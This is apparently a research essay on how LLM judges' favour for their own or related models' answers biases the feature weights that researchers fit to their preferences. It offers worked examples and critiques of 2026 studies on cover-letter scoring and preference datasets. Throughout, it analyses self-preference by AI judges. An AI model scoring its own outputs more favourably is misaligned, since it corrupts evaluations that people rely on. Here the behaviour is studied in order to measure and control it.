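Write Δu for how much more the judge likes answer A than answer B, in log-odds, and suppose that

Δu = w·Δx + γΔs

As before, Δx is the list of feature differences and w is the list of true weights. Δs is 1 if the judge wrote A, −1 if it wrote B, and 0 if it wrote neither or both. The own-text effect γ is also in log-odds. The order of the answers is random, so all the differences average zero and the model needs no intercept.

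Suppose for now that a researcher can observe Δu directly and fits it by least squares, with Δx as the only predictor. Least squares chooses the weights ŵ that minimise the average of (Δu − ŵ·Δx)². At the minimum, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with every feature, which means that

Σŵ = E[ΔxΔu]

Here E is an average over all pairs in the pool, and Σ = E[ΔxΔxᵀ]. Replacing Δu with the model above turns the right-hand side into Σw + γc, where c = E[ΔxΔs]. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives

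ŵ = w + γΣ⁻¹c

The second term is the bias. It depends on c, a vector that holds the average of ΔxΔs for each feature. ΔxΔs is the judge's value minus the rival's in pairs that contain one of the judge's own answers, and 0 in all other pairs. Each entry of c is therefore the share of pairs that contain one of the judge's answers, multiplied by the average of this difference in those pairs.

The matrix Σ measures how much each feature difference varies and how much the differences vary together. The product Σ⁻¹c gives the weights of a regression that uses the features to predict which answer the judge wrote. The bias is γ times the weights of this crude authorship detector, so most of the judge's favour for its own answers ends up in the weights of the features that best identify the author.

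The bias vanishes if γ is zero or if the judge's answers match their rivals' on every feature. The second condition rarely holds, even when all the models get the same instructions. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters from the same CVs and job advertisements, with a target of 350 to 400 words. GPT-5 averaged 44.1 commas per letter and GPT-4o-mini averaged 18.4.

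### A worked example

In an invented example, a judge compares its own answers with those of one rival model. Length is the only feature, measured in units of 100 words. Each extra unit adds w = 0.2 to the log-odds that the judge picks an answer, and being the judge's own answer adds γ = 0.5. The judge's answers are on average one unit longer than the rival's. The difference in length has a variance of 1 across pairs, so the judge's answer is shorter in about 16% of them.

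Σ is the square of the average gap plus the variance around it, so Σ = 1 + 1 = 2, and c = 1. The fitted weight is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.45, more than twice the true weight of 0.2. The table shows results for the same judge on other candidate pools.

| Candidate pool | Σ | c | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer in every pair, one unit longer on average | 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Own answer in every pair, one unit shorter on average | 2 | −1 | −0.05 |
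| No own answers | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Own answer in half the pairs, one unit longer on average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

The judge's preference for length is the same in every row. In the second row the fitted weight on length even has the wrong sign, so a researcher would report that the judge slightly prefers shorter answers.

The first two rows can also describe two different judges. Suppose a long-winded model and a brief one judge each other's answers, and both have a true weight of 0.2 on length and an own-text effect of 0.5. The long-winded model gets a fitted weight of 0.45 and the brief one −0.05. The models differ only in whose answers they favour, but the fitted weights make it look as if they disagree about length.

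Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the bias, because the bias depends on averages over the pool and not on sampling error. It only narrows the confidence interval around 0.45. Standardising the feature doesn't help either, since it rescales the true weight and the bias by the same factor.

The bias also doesn't grow steadily with the difference in style. If p is the share of pairs with an own answer and m is the average gap in length, the bias in this example is

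γpm / (1 + pm²)

When every pair includes one of the judge's own answers, a gap of 50 words gives a bias of 0.20, 100 words gives 0.25, and 300 words gives 0.15. The bias is smaller at 300 words because a small weight per unit is enough to account for the whole 0.5 when the gap is very large.

The bias can also distort the weight of a feature on which the authors don't differ on average. Suppose the fit also includes a rating of detail with a true weight of 0.2, and both models' answers are equally detailed on average. Among pairs with the same authors in the same order, the differences in length and in detail each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. The fitted weights are then 0.49 for length and 0.06 for detail. The weight on detail falls because, among pairs with the same difference in length, the judge's own answer tends to be the less detailed one, so the fit attributes some of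 the judge's preference for its own answers to low detail.

### Slopes within and between authors

The 0.45 is an average of two different relationships, one in the first-pool pairs where the judge wrote A and the other in those where it wrote B.

Inside either group, authorship is constant. One more unit of length raises Δu by 0.2, which is the within-author slope.

The between-author slope comes from the averages of the two groups. Where the judge wrote A, Δx averages 1 and Δu averages 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Where it wrote B, the averages are −1 and −0.7. The line through these two points rises by 0.7 per unit of length. This slope includes the whole own-text effect because the author differs between the groups as well as the length.

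Least squares weights the two slopes by their shares of the feature's variance:

fitted weight = within share × within-author slope + between share × between-author slope

In the first pool, the variance within the groups and the variance between their averages are both 1, so each slope counts for half and the result is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45. In the pool where half the pairs include the judge's own answers, the between-author variance is only 0.5 of a total of 1.5, so the result is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.37. For the judge that writes shorter answers, the between-author slope is −0.3, and averaging it with 0.2 gives −0.05.

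The weight of 0.45 is better for guessing the winner of a pair from this pool by length alone. The causal weight, which is the effect of adding 100 words to an answer, is 0.2.

### Many authors

Most pools contain more than two authors, and a judge may favour several of them to different degrees. The model then needs an author effect for each one:

Δu = w·Δx + a·Δs

Here a is the vector of the judge's author effects, and Δs has one entry per author, equal to 1 if that author wrote A, −1 if it wrote B and 0 otherwise. The fitted weights become w + Σ⁻¹Ca, where C = E[ΔxΔsᵀ] measures how each feature is associated with each author. Only differences between the author effects matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels in every pair.

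With one feature and every pairing of authors equally common, the bias is

2·cov(a, m) / (V + 2·var(m))

Here m is an author's average value of the feature, and V is the variance of Δx among pairs with the same two authors in the same order. The covariance and variance are taken across authors, dividing by the number of authors minus one. The weight on length is therefore too high if the judge favours authors that write long answers, whatever the reason.

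Suppose a pool has four authors: the judge, a sibling from the same developer and two unrelated models. The author effects are 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0, and the judge and its sibling write answers one unit longer than the others. With w = 0.2 and V = 1 as before, the fitted weight is 0.36. Deleting the judge's own answers lowers it only to 0.32, because the sibling's answers are just as long and get most of the same favour.

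The judge's own answers appear in a smaller share of the pairs when the pool of authors is large. If the judge is one of 20 equally common authors, its answers appear in a tenth of the pairs. An own-text effect of 0.5 then raises the weight only from 0.2 to about 0.25, assuming the other 19 models write answers of similar length. The other author effects do not shrink in this way. A preference for one author that all judges share would push all their weights in the same direction, so agreement between judges doesn't show that a weight is right.

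The hidden groups can also be themes among candidates written by a single model. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed about 200 names for fictional cities in themed runs, such as four names based on the seasons. When it later chose between pairs of names, it favoured some themes, such as mythology, and disfavoured others, such as chess strategy. If mythological names contain more vowels, a regression that omits theme will overstate the model's preference for vowels.

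### The logistic case

Researchers usually observe only which answer the judge picked, so they fit a logistic regression, for which the formula is approximate. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derive a version for clinical trials that omit patient characteristics affecting the outcome. In the notation used here, it is

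ŵ ≈ (w + γΣ⁻¹c) / √(1 + 0.346·γ²·τ²)

The numerator is the least-squares result. In the denominator, τ² is the part of the variance of Δs that the features don't explain, and 0.346 comes from approximating the logistic curve with a normal one. In the first pool of the example, τ² is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, the denominator is 1.02, and the fitted weight is 0.44.

The derivation assumes normally distributed variables, but Δs in that pool is always 1 or −1. Solving the logistic equations numerically for the example gives 0.46, so the simple formula's 0.45 is close enough for an own-text effect of this size.

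The denominator exceeds 1 even when authorship is unrelated to every feature, so omitting authorship shrinks the weights even without confounding. This doesn't happen in least squares. Suppose one answer in every pair is one unit longer, the true length weight is 0.20, the own-text effect is 0.5, and the judge is equally likely to have written either answer. The longer answer wins 66.8% of the time if it is the judge's own (log-odds 0.7) and 42.6% if it is the rival's (log-odds −0.3). The average is 54.7%, which gives a fitted length weight of 0.19 instead of 0.20. With an own-text effect of 2, the fitted weight falls to 0.08.

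Leaving favour for an author out of a logistic model shrinks the weight on length because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1. Strong favour pushes the judge's probabilities towards those ends, where a difference in length can hardly change them, and averaging over such pairs makes length look less important than it is. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) notes that this shrinkage grows with the variance of the omitted variable and the size of its effect. In one simulation by Matthews and Badi, omitting two strong influences on the outcome reduced the estimated treatment effect from 0.5 to 0.206, even though treatment was assigned at random. Their formula predicted 0.220.

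Medical statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. Pearce (2026) writes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies* that adjusting an odds ratio for another risk factor can change it even when there is no confounding. *Making apples from oranges* argues that including the extra variable changes which quantity the regression estimates. In the example, 0.20 is the effect of length on a pair whose authors are known, and 0.19 is the effect on the judge's average choices.

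The shrinkage distorts feature weights less than the bias in the numerator does. The denominator is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change how a judge ranks features and only makes weights hard to compare between judges. Cao and colleagues divide each judge's weights by their average absolute size before measuring how much judges differ. This removes a common shrinkage factor, but not the part of a weight that comes from favour for an author.

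### Why reliability and accuracy don't reveal the bias

Researchers commonly defend fitted weights with two checks. In a split-half test, they divide the pairs in half, fit the weights on each half and correlate the two sets of weights. In a held-out test, they fit the weights on some of the pairs and use them to predict the judge's choices on the rest.

Cao and colleagues report split-half correlations and held-out accuracy for 19 judges and 87 features, with no term for authorship in the regression. The correlations between the two halves range from 0.837 to 0.973. A standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), estimates what the correlation r would be if each half were as large as the full dataset, and raises the range to 0.911 to 0.986. The fits predict about 82% of the judges' choices on held-out pairs. These good results show that the weights are not noise.

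Agreement between two random halves of a pool cannot show that the weights are free of favour for an author, though. Both halves contain the same authors in the same proportions, so they have the same Σ and c. In the worked example, both halves give 0.45, and they agree more closely as the sample grows.

Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the bias either, because the biased weight predicts better as long as the pool stays the same. In the first pool, predicting Δu with the true weight of 0.2 leaves an average squared error of 0.25, while using 0.45 leaves 0.125. The biased weight has the lower error because it reflects what length indicates about the author. If the researcher counts only correctly predicted choices, the two weights perform identically, because with length as the only feature, any positive weight predicts that the longer answer wins.

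The bias does show up when the authors change. In the pool where the judge's answers are one unit shorter than the rival's, a weight of 0.45 gives an average squared error of 0.625, while the true weight still gives 0.25.

Cao and colleagues also have some evidence that such relationships can depend strongly on the pool, although it comes from the datasets' own preference labels, not the judges' verdicts. The more verbose answer is preferred in 79% of pairs in a dataset called Nectar, but in only 27% of pairs in one called PPE Best-of-K. They attribute such reversals both to what the labels reward and to how each dataset's builders constructed the pairs. A split-half test within either dataset would not reveal this dependence on the pool.

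### Four routes from favour to weights

So far, γ has stood for any extra favour towards the judge's own answers. The explanations for self-preference differ in how that favour arises and how it affects the weights. In the table, the true weight is always 0.2. "With own answers" means that every pair includes one of the judge's own answers, which is one unit longer than the rival's except in the case of inflated ratings.

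| What the judge does | Fitted weight with own answers | Fitted weight without them |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to authorship through something no feature measures | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Rewards predictable text from anyone | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Likes a measured feature that its own answers have | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rates the features itself and inflates its own ratings | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.20 |

The model exactly describes a judge that favours its own answers because it recognises them. The fitted weights are then biased whenever the judge's answers differ from its rivals' in the measured features, but the within-author slope is correct. The same is true if the judge likes an unmeasured trait, such as a cheerful tone, that is constant across each author's answers. If tone varies from answer to answer and correlates with length, the within-author slope is biased too.

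Predictability nearly always varies in this way. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each unit of predictability, and its own answers are one unit more predictable to it than the rival's. Suppose also that, among answers by the same author, each unit of length comes with 0.4 more units of predictability. The between-author slope is still 0.7, but the within-author slope rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the fitted weight is 0.55. Removing the judge's own answers lowers the weight only to 0.4, because the judge rewards predictable text whoever wrote it.

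Whether 0.4 is biased depends on why long answers are more predictable. If adding words makes a text more predictable, 0.4 is the full effect of adding them. If instead some questions invite answers that are both long and conventional, the effect of adding words is only 0.2. The best evidence for the route through predictability is that the family effect found by Awuni and colleagues shrank once they controlled for predictability. This evidence is only correlational.

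A judge can also prefer its own answers just because they have features it values. If it values length at 0.2 per unit and its answers are one unit longer, it favours them by 0.2 in log-odds, which turns an even match into a 55% chance of winning. In this case the fitted weights are correct and explain the self-preference. There is no separate author effect, so the slopes within and between authors are equal. Comparing these slopes distinguishes a judge that really values length at 0.45 from one with a true weight of 0.2 and an own-text effect of 0.5, even though the ordinary fit gives 0.45 for both.

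Pagan and colleagues argue that this is mostly what happens with their cover letters. They had nine of the 11 models also score the letters from 1 to 10, and regressed each judge's scores on 19 features of the writing. Similarity to the job advertisement had the largest average weight. GPT-4o-mini's letters were unusually similar to the advertisements, which adds 0.36 points to GPT-4o-mini's predicted scores for them. GPT-5's letters were less similar than average, which lowers GPT-5's predicted scores for them by 0.45 points. GPT-4o-mini gave similarity the lowest weight of the nine judges, so the others rewarded its letters for it even more.

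Pagan and colleagues checked whether authorship had a remaining effect on the scores that judges gave when they saw both the CV and the letter. The job, the judge's score for the CV alone and the judge's general severity explained 90.6% of the variance in these scores. Adding the writer's identity raised this to 91.1%, and adding the text features instead raised it to 91.0%. They conclude that an unmeasured "writer fingerprint" could explain little more of the variance.

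This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the averages of 11 writers can differ in only ten independent ways, and some combination of the 20 features in this part of the analysis can reproduce almost any pattern of author effects. Even if the judges responded only to authorship, the features could still explain much of the same variance through omitted-variable bias. The writer term also gives each writer one effect across all judges, so it can't capture a judge's special favour for its own letters. Comparing slopes among letters by the same writer would be a stronger test.

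Inflated ratings can arise only for features that need a reader, such as clarity. Pombal and colleagues found errors of this kind when judges marked their own failed answers as meeting a criterion. Suppose that the judge and its rival write equally clearly, and that the judge rates its own answers one unit higher. The fitted weight then depends on how the judge reaches its verdict:

- If the verdict follows the inflated ratings, the fitted weight is 0.2. It correctly describes how the judge uses its ratings, but the self-preference is inside the ratings, where a column for authorship would not find it.
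- If the verdict follows the real clarity, the inflation is only measurement error, and the weight falls to 0.1.
- If the verdict follows the real clarity plus an own-text effect of 0.5, the weight is 0.35. The judge's liking for its own text raises both its rating and its verdict, so clarity seems to matter more than it does.

The third case seems the most likely for a judge that simply rates its own work highly. It produces a bias even though the two authors don't differ in the feature.

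Ratings from other models reduce the problem, provided that those models don't favour the same author. Cao and colleagues refitted each judge's choices using the majority rating of all their judges. Accuracy went from 82.2% to 82.0%, and the average correlation between different judges' weights fell from 0.609 to 0.575. If judges' weights differed mainly because each judge inflated its own ratings, sharing the ratings should have made the weights more alike. But some of the pairs in the dataset, such as forum replies by people, contain nothing that the judges wrote, so the result is only weak evidence of how judges rate their own answers.

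## What studies of fitted weights show about authorship

Judges' favour for certain authors can distort the feature weights fitted to their choices. In real data, the size of the distortion depends on how strong that favour is and how much the authors differ in style. Three large studies from 2026 bear on this. Pagan and colleagues know which model wrote each text, so they can compare authors and features directly. Cao and colleagues have more judges and features, but their regression doesn't include authorship. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares judges' weights with people's on the same answers.

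### Eleven authors and nine judges

Pagan and colleagues took ten real job advertisements and chose 50 real CVs for each. Half of the CVs were the closest matches to the advertisement (high fit) and half came from the middle of the ranking (moderate fit). Each of the 11 models then wrote a cover letter for every candidate, which gave 5,500 letters. Nine of the models, all commercial, also served as judges. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop and only wrote letters. Each judge scored every CV alone, every letter alone and each letter with its CV, four times each, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

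The preference gap is a judge's average score for one author's letters minus its average score for all letters. Every author wrote for every candidate, so neither the quality of the candidates nor the leniency of the judge affects the gap. When the judges saw only the letter, they scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points above average on the ten-point scale, GPT-4o-mini's 0.44 above and Llama-3.1-8B's 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest positive gap fell to 0.12, and GPT-4o-mini's letters fell to 0.05 below average.

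The judges largely agree about authors. When two judges rank the eleven letters for the same candidate, their rankings correlate at 0.63 on average without the CV and at 0.27 with it.

The gap doesn't correct for an author's general popularity, so a judge's gap for its own letters overstates its self-preference if other judges also score those letters above average. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Subtracting the average gap that the other eight judges gave the same letters leaves roughly 0.13, 0.08 and 0.02 points. The same correction would probably show that Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly favors its own letters, although its gap for them is almost exactly zero, which Pagan and colleagues treat as no self-preference. Its letters won only 47% of comparisons when other models judged them, the lowest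 share among the nine commercial authors, so the other judges probably score them below average.

### What the largest weights measure

To explain the gaps, Pagan and colleagues fitted a ridge regression for each judge. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(score − b − w·x)² + λΣw²

The first sum runs over letters and the second over features. The penalty λ keeps the weights stable when features overlap. Since the judges scored letters one at a time, x holds the features of a single letter, and each weight is the change in score, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in its feature.

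The 19 features for the letter-only scores include the letter's similarity in meaning to the job advertisement, a readability score, measures of emotion, and counts of words, sentences, paragraphs and commas. Similarity has a positive weight for all nine judges, with an average of 0.83. Readability has the next largest average weight, 0.30.

However, the regression contains only these features, with no term for the candidate. The researchers chose high-fit candidates because their CVs resembled the advertisement, so their letters resemble it too. The judges scored these letters 1.89 points higher on average. If these letters are also one standard deviation more similar to the advertisement than the others, the regression would assign similarity a weight of about 0.47, more than half of the reported average, even for a judge that responded only to the candidate's suitability.

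Readability has the same problem, since almost every author wrote simpler letters for the stronger candidates. Its weight is also hard to interpret because the readability formula depends on words per sentence and syllables per word, and the regression already includes word count, sentence count and average word length. With those held fixed, readability can vary almost only with the number of syllables in words of a given length, which has little to do with how easy a letter is to read.

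One way to check the weights is to use them to predict the gaps. Pagan and colleagues multiply each author's average style by the judges' weights and add up the results for all nine judges. Dividing by nine puts the total on the same scale as the average gap. For GPT-4o-mini's letters without the CV, the features predict a gap of +0.33, and the real gap is +0.44. For DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters with the CV, they predict +0.27, but the real gap is +0.10. One likely reason is that the weights come mostly from differences between candidates, and judges reward the same features less when those features only distinguish one author's letters from another's.

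### Self-preference calculated from the weights

Pagan and colleagues also use the weights to calculate how much a judge's particular tastes favour its own writing:

net self-preference = Σ(own weight − average weight) × own style

A judge's net self-preference is a sum over the features. Each feature contributes the judge's weight minus the judges' average weight, multiplied by how far the judge's own letters are from the average letter on that feature, in standard deviations. For example, GPT-4o-mini's letters are 0.59 standard deviations more similar to the advertisement than average. Its weight on similarity is 0.60, the lowest of the nine judges, and the judges' average is 0.83, so similarity contributes (0.60 − 0.83) × 0.59 = −0.14 points. Across all 19 features, GPT-4o-mini has the most negative net self-preference of the nine, although the judges reward the features of its letters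 most.

This looks like the opposite of self-preference, but GPT-4o-mini also spreads its scores less than the others:

| Judge | Weight on similarity | High-fit minus moderate-fit score | Weight divided by score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.10 | 2.59 | 0.42 |
| Average of the nine judges | 0.83 | 1.89 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o-mini's weight on similarity is low mostly because its scores are less spread out than average. Stretching them to the average spread would raise the weight to 0.89 and change the contribution from −0.14 to about +0.03. GPT-4o-mini rewards similarity about as much as the other judges do, relative to how far apart it scores strong and weaker candidates.

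GPT-4o-mini's low weight also depends on whether the CV is visible. When it is, similarity contributes 0.41 points to GPT-4o-mini's predicted score for its own letters, which implies a weight of about 0.7. The judges' average weight falls to 0.60, so GPT-4o-mini moves from the lowest weight to one of the highest, even though the letters and their authors are the same.

Net self-preference can't separate a taste for certain features from a preference for one's own text, because favour for one's own text leaks into the weights it is calculated from. Take a judge that has the average weights but adds γ points to its own letters, which make up one in eleven. In an unpenalised fit, its net self-preference would be

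γ × (10/11) × R²

Here R² is the share of variation the features explain in whether the judge wrote a letter. If γ is 0.2 points and R² is 0.5, net self-preference is 0.09 points, and it would look like a taste for certain features even though the judge has no unusual tastes.

Self-preference distorts any single weight only slightly in this pool. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the longest words of the 11 authors, 1.29 standard deviations above average. If word length were the only feature in the fit, an own-text effect of 0.2 points would raise Haiku's weight on it by 0.2 × 1.29/11, or about 0.02. Authors that every judge favours could distort the weights more, since their letters affect all nine sets.

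### Equal explanatory power

Pagan and colleagues argue against an unmeasured "writer fingerprint" because the features explain about as much of the variation in scores as the author's identity does. When the judges see only the letter, the features explain more than identity does. The job, the judge's score for the CV and the judge's severity together explain 0.669 of the variation. Adding the author's identity raises this to 0.695, and adding the features instead raises it to 0.706.

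This comparison favors the features, though, because they vary among letters by the same author, partly with the candidate's suitability, while authorship stays constant. The features can therefore explain more than authorship does even if the judges respond strongly to it.

Omitted-variable bias can also make a response to authorship look like a response to the features. Suppose the judges react to authorship for reasons unrelated to the features, but the features reveal who wrote each letter well enough to reproduce 80% of this reaction. Then 0.8 × 0.026 = 0.021 of the 0.037 that the features add to the letter-only regression would be a response to authorship.

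A more informative measure would be how much authorship improves the regression's predictions of the judges' choices when the features are already included. If it didn't improve them, that would be evidence against a large reaction to authors beyond their measured style. It still wouldn't show whether the judges respond to style or to authorship when the two are correlated.

Shares of variance are also a poor way to detect self-preference. If all nine judges added 0.2 points to their own letters, the variance of the scores would rise by 0.2² × (1/11) × (10/11), or about 0.003 squared points. That is less than 0.1% of the total variance, which is roughly 4 squared points. It would barely show in figures with three decimal places, and the author term couldn't capture it anyway because that term is the same for all judges.

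Authorship can change decisions even when it explains little of the variance. With the CV visible, it adds only 0.004 to the share of variance explained. But when the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, weaker candidates displaced 7.3 percentage points more of the stronger ones than when both groups used the same author, or about two more of the 25 stronger candidates for each job.

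The comparison of explained variance is therefore good evidence that measurable style can account for much of the judges' shared preferences, but weak evidence against self-preference.

### Nineteen judges with different weights

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Their 21 judges compared the answers in each pair on 87 features, one at a time and in both orders, which took 182.7 million model calls. In the logistic regression, a feature counts as +1 or −1 if the judge names the same answer in both orders, and as 0 otherwise. The main analysis leaves out two judges because they mostly chose whichever answer came second.

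Each judge's weights are highly reproducible, but the weights of different judges correlate at only 0.609 on average. To see whether noise could explain this, Cao and colleagues simulated 19 judges that all had the same true weights. The simulated judges' fitted weights correlated at 0.944, so the real judges' weights do differ.

Judges that favour certain authors could produce such differences, and the simulation doesn't test for this because its verdicts depend only on the features. But self-preference can't be the main cause, because most of the pairs are older than the judges. All 21 judges were released in 2025 or 2026, while 13 of the 17 datasets, which supply 41,752 of the 50,013 pairs, come from papers published in 2024 or earlier. At most 17% of the pairs could therefore contain one of the judges' own answers, and the share for any single judge is probably much smaller.

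Judges may still favour older models from their own family, or other authors, but this favour would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If all the judges had the same true weights and each judge's favour for authors added independent errors to them, a correlation of 0.65 (0.609 divided by the simulated 0.944) would require errors about 74% as large as the variation in the true weights. Real differences in what the judges reward more plausibly explain most of the gap.

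Those differences affect predictions less than one might expect from the correlation. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of correctly predicted choices fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. Many of the 87 features, such as depth, detail and completeness, overlap, so two quite different sets of weights can favour the same answer.

Some weights also change a lot when they are refitted to the majority's ratings instead of each judge's own. The table gives average weights, scaled so that a typical weight has a size of 1.

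| Feature | Judge's own ratings | Majority ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Quality of the strategy | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Calibration (confidence that matches the evidence) | 1.92 | 3.26 |

The weight on harmfulness falls by more than half. A judge that disfavors an answer may be more likely to label it harmful, which would distort the weight in the same way as inflated ratings of its own answers. But the weight on calibration rises, so this can't be the only change.

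### The same judges on different datasets

The most relevant results on pool dependence are in an appendix, where Cao and colleagues refitted the judges' weights within each dataset. These are some of the average correlations:

| Dataset | Between different judges | Between two halves for the same judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.409 | 0.640 | 0.64 |
| RewardBench | 0.393 | 0.702 | 0.56 |
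| HelpSteer2 | 0.320 | 0.599 | 0.53 |
| MT-Bench | 0.175 | 0.780 | 0.22 |

At least some judges' weights must depend on the dataset, because the ratio ranges from 0.22 to 0.64 in these four datasets, where the weights are relatively reproducible. If each judge had one fixed set of weights, two judges would be about equally alike in every dataset once noise is taken into account.

A judge's weights may differ between datasets because different authors wrote the responses, but also because the datasets contain different questions. A judge may reasonably care more about correctness in a maths problem than in a request for a poem. A feature that hardly varies in a dataset also gets a less reliable weight, which the penalty pulls closer to zero. Cao and colleagues don't report how strongly a judge's weights correlate between datasets, although they could calculate this from their fits.

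The reversal on verbosity between Nectar and PPE Best-of-K can't fill this gap, because it concerns the datasets' preference labels, not the judges' weights. RM-Bench shows how completely the choice of pairs can determine what such labels seem to reward. It has a good and a bad answer to each question, each in three styles, giving nine possible pairings. Cao and colleagues used only pairs in which the good answer is plain and the bad one is elaborate and formatted. The longer answer is the right choice in only 3.8% of these pairs. Fitting new weights to these labels raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 94.4%, probably because the new weights could draw on length and formatting. Pairing elaborate good answers with plain bad ones would presumably have reversed the sign of the weight on length.

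### Judges and people on the same answers

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* fits weights for people as well as for judges. It uses 27,734 pairs of answers from three datasets of human preferences, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. The researchers derived the features from the answers instead of choosing them by hand. They converted each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder, a small neural network, describes each difference with about four active features out of 32. GPT-5.1 then described each feature in words, and 18 of the descriptions passed a test on new examples.

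The predicted difference in win rate from fulfilling harmful requests instead of refusing them is about six percentage points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. The predicted difference from describing a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy is at least seven points lower for all three LLM judges than for people.

When a regression leaves out the author, comparing judges' weights with people's can reduce the resulting error. Both sets of weights come from the same answers, so if judges and people favour an author equally, the errors roughly cancel when one set is subtracted from the other. If judges favour the author more than people do, the effect of that extra favour remains in the difference.

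GPT-5.1 preferred answers by OpenAI models at a rate 12 percentage points higher than people did, which suggests that it gives them extra favour. Suppose it had the same true weights as people but added 0.49 to the log-odds of every OpenAI answer, enough to turn an even match into a 62% chance of winning. Suppose also that half of the pairs contain one OpenAI answer and that, when a feature is active in those pairs, it points to the OpenAI answer 70% of the time. The feature's fitted weight would then rise by 0.49 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 0.10, and the predicted difference in win rate would rise by about five points. The reported differences between judges and people are of similar size, so some of them could come from GPT-5.1's favour for OpenAI's answers.

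The study suggests an effect in the opposite direction, with a feature explaining part of GPT-5.1's favour for OpenAI answers. In about 25% of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people didn't, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active for the OpenAI answer. But GPT-5.1 rewards fulfilling such requests less than people do, so this explanation makes sense only if the OpenAI answer was the one that refused. The 25% also needs a baseline, since the average feature is active in about an eighth of all pairs. The 12-point difference doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 favours OpenAI in particular. If Claude and Gemini also prefer these answers more often than people do, the difference may reflect a preference common to all three models.

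The named features leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. The study measures how often the regression gives answer A a higher chance of being chosen in a pair where the judge chose A than in a pair where it chose B. Guessing would score 0.5. The autoencoder's features score 0.61 for GPT-5.1, 0.65 for Claude and 0.66 for Gemini. Features from a neural network trained to predict the judges' choices score 0.81 to 0.84, but few of them have a clear meaning. The texts therefore contain a lot of information about the judges' choices that the named features miss, which could include clues to who wrote an answer.

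Judges and people can also differ when no model wrote the answers. On forum replies to legal questions, the gap in win rate between answers with more of a feature and answers with less is up to about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for the forum's users. Self-preference is an unlikely cause because the replies come from Reddit. These results need checking because GPT-5.1 and the users agreed on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. By comparison, Cao and colleagues' judges matched the labels in a related Reddit dataset 58% of the time. Reddit users may prefer the opposite of what GPT-5.1 does, but labels reversed during processing would also produce the low agreement, and would reverse every weight fitted to the users' choices.

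### Changing only the authors

The algebra implies that a judge's fitted weights depend on the authors in the candidate pool, and the differences between datasets are consistent with this. But no published study seems to have measured the effect directly by fitting one judge's weights, changing only the authors, and fitting them again.

Pagan and colleagues' letters would suit a first test because all 11 authors wrote for the same candidates. A researcher could remove the letters by one or more authors, refit each judge's weights and measure how much they change, without changing the jobs or the CVs. The weights should stay in raw units, since restandardising the features in the smaller pool would also change the weights.

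Removing a judge's own letters would probably change little, because an own-text effect of 0.2 points moves even an extreme feature's weight by only about 0.02. Removing the authors that all the judges favour would be more informative. With only the letter visible, the authors' average gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. If those gaps came from something other than the measured features, but lined up exactly with a feature whose author averages have a standard deviation of 0.6, they would change its weight by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points, more than half of the average weight on readability. If the weights hardly changed after removing letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, Pagan and colleagues' claim that the judges respond to style would be much stronger.

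## Controls that separate authorship from content

A researcher can keep a judge's preference for an author out of the feature weights by adding authorship to the regression, or by choosing pairs of answers in which authorship makes no difference. Each control depends on assumptions about why the judge favours the author, and some controls also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

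### One term per author

The most common control gives each model that wrote candidates a term of its own:

P(A preferred) = σ(b + a_A − a_B + w·Δx)

Here a_A and a_B are the author effects of the models that wrote answers A and B. The rest is the usual logistic regression. Without the features, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to turn wins and losses into ratings of players or teams. Only the differences between author effects matter, so the researcher sets one effect to zero or makes them sum to zero.

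In an invented example, a judge adds 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing an answer for every extra 100 words and 0.5 if it wrote the answer. Its answers average 100 words more than its only rival's, so a fit on length alone attributes part of the authorship effect to length and gives a weight of 0.45 per 100 words. Adding an author term to the fit restores the true weight of 0.2. This has the same effect on the length weight as subtracting from each pair the average for pairs with the same authors in the same order, which leaves only the effect of length within those groups. When the judge wrote answer A, the average log-odds of choosing A are 0.7, and subtracting the length effect gives the author effect, 0.7 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.5.

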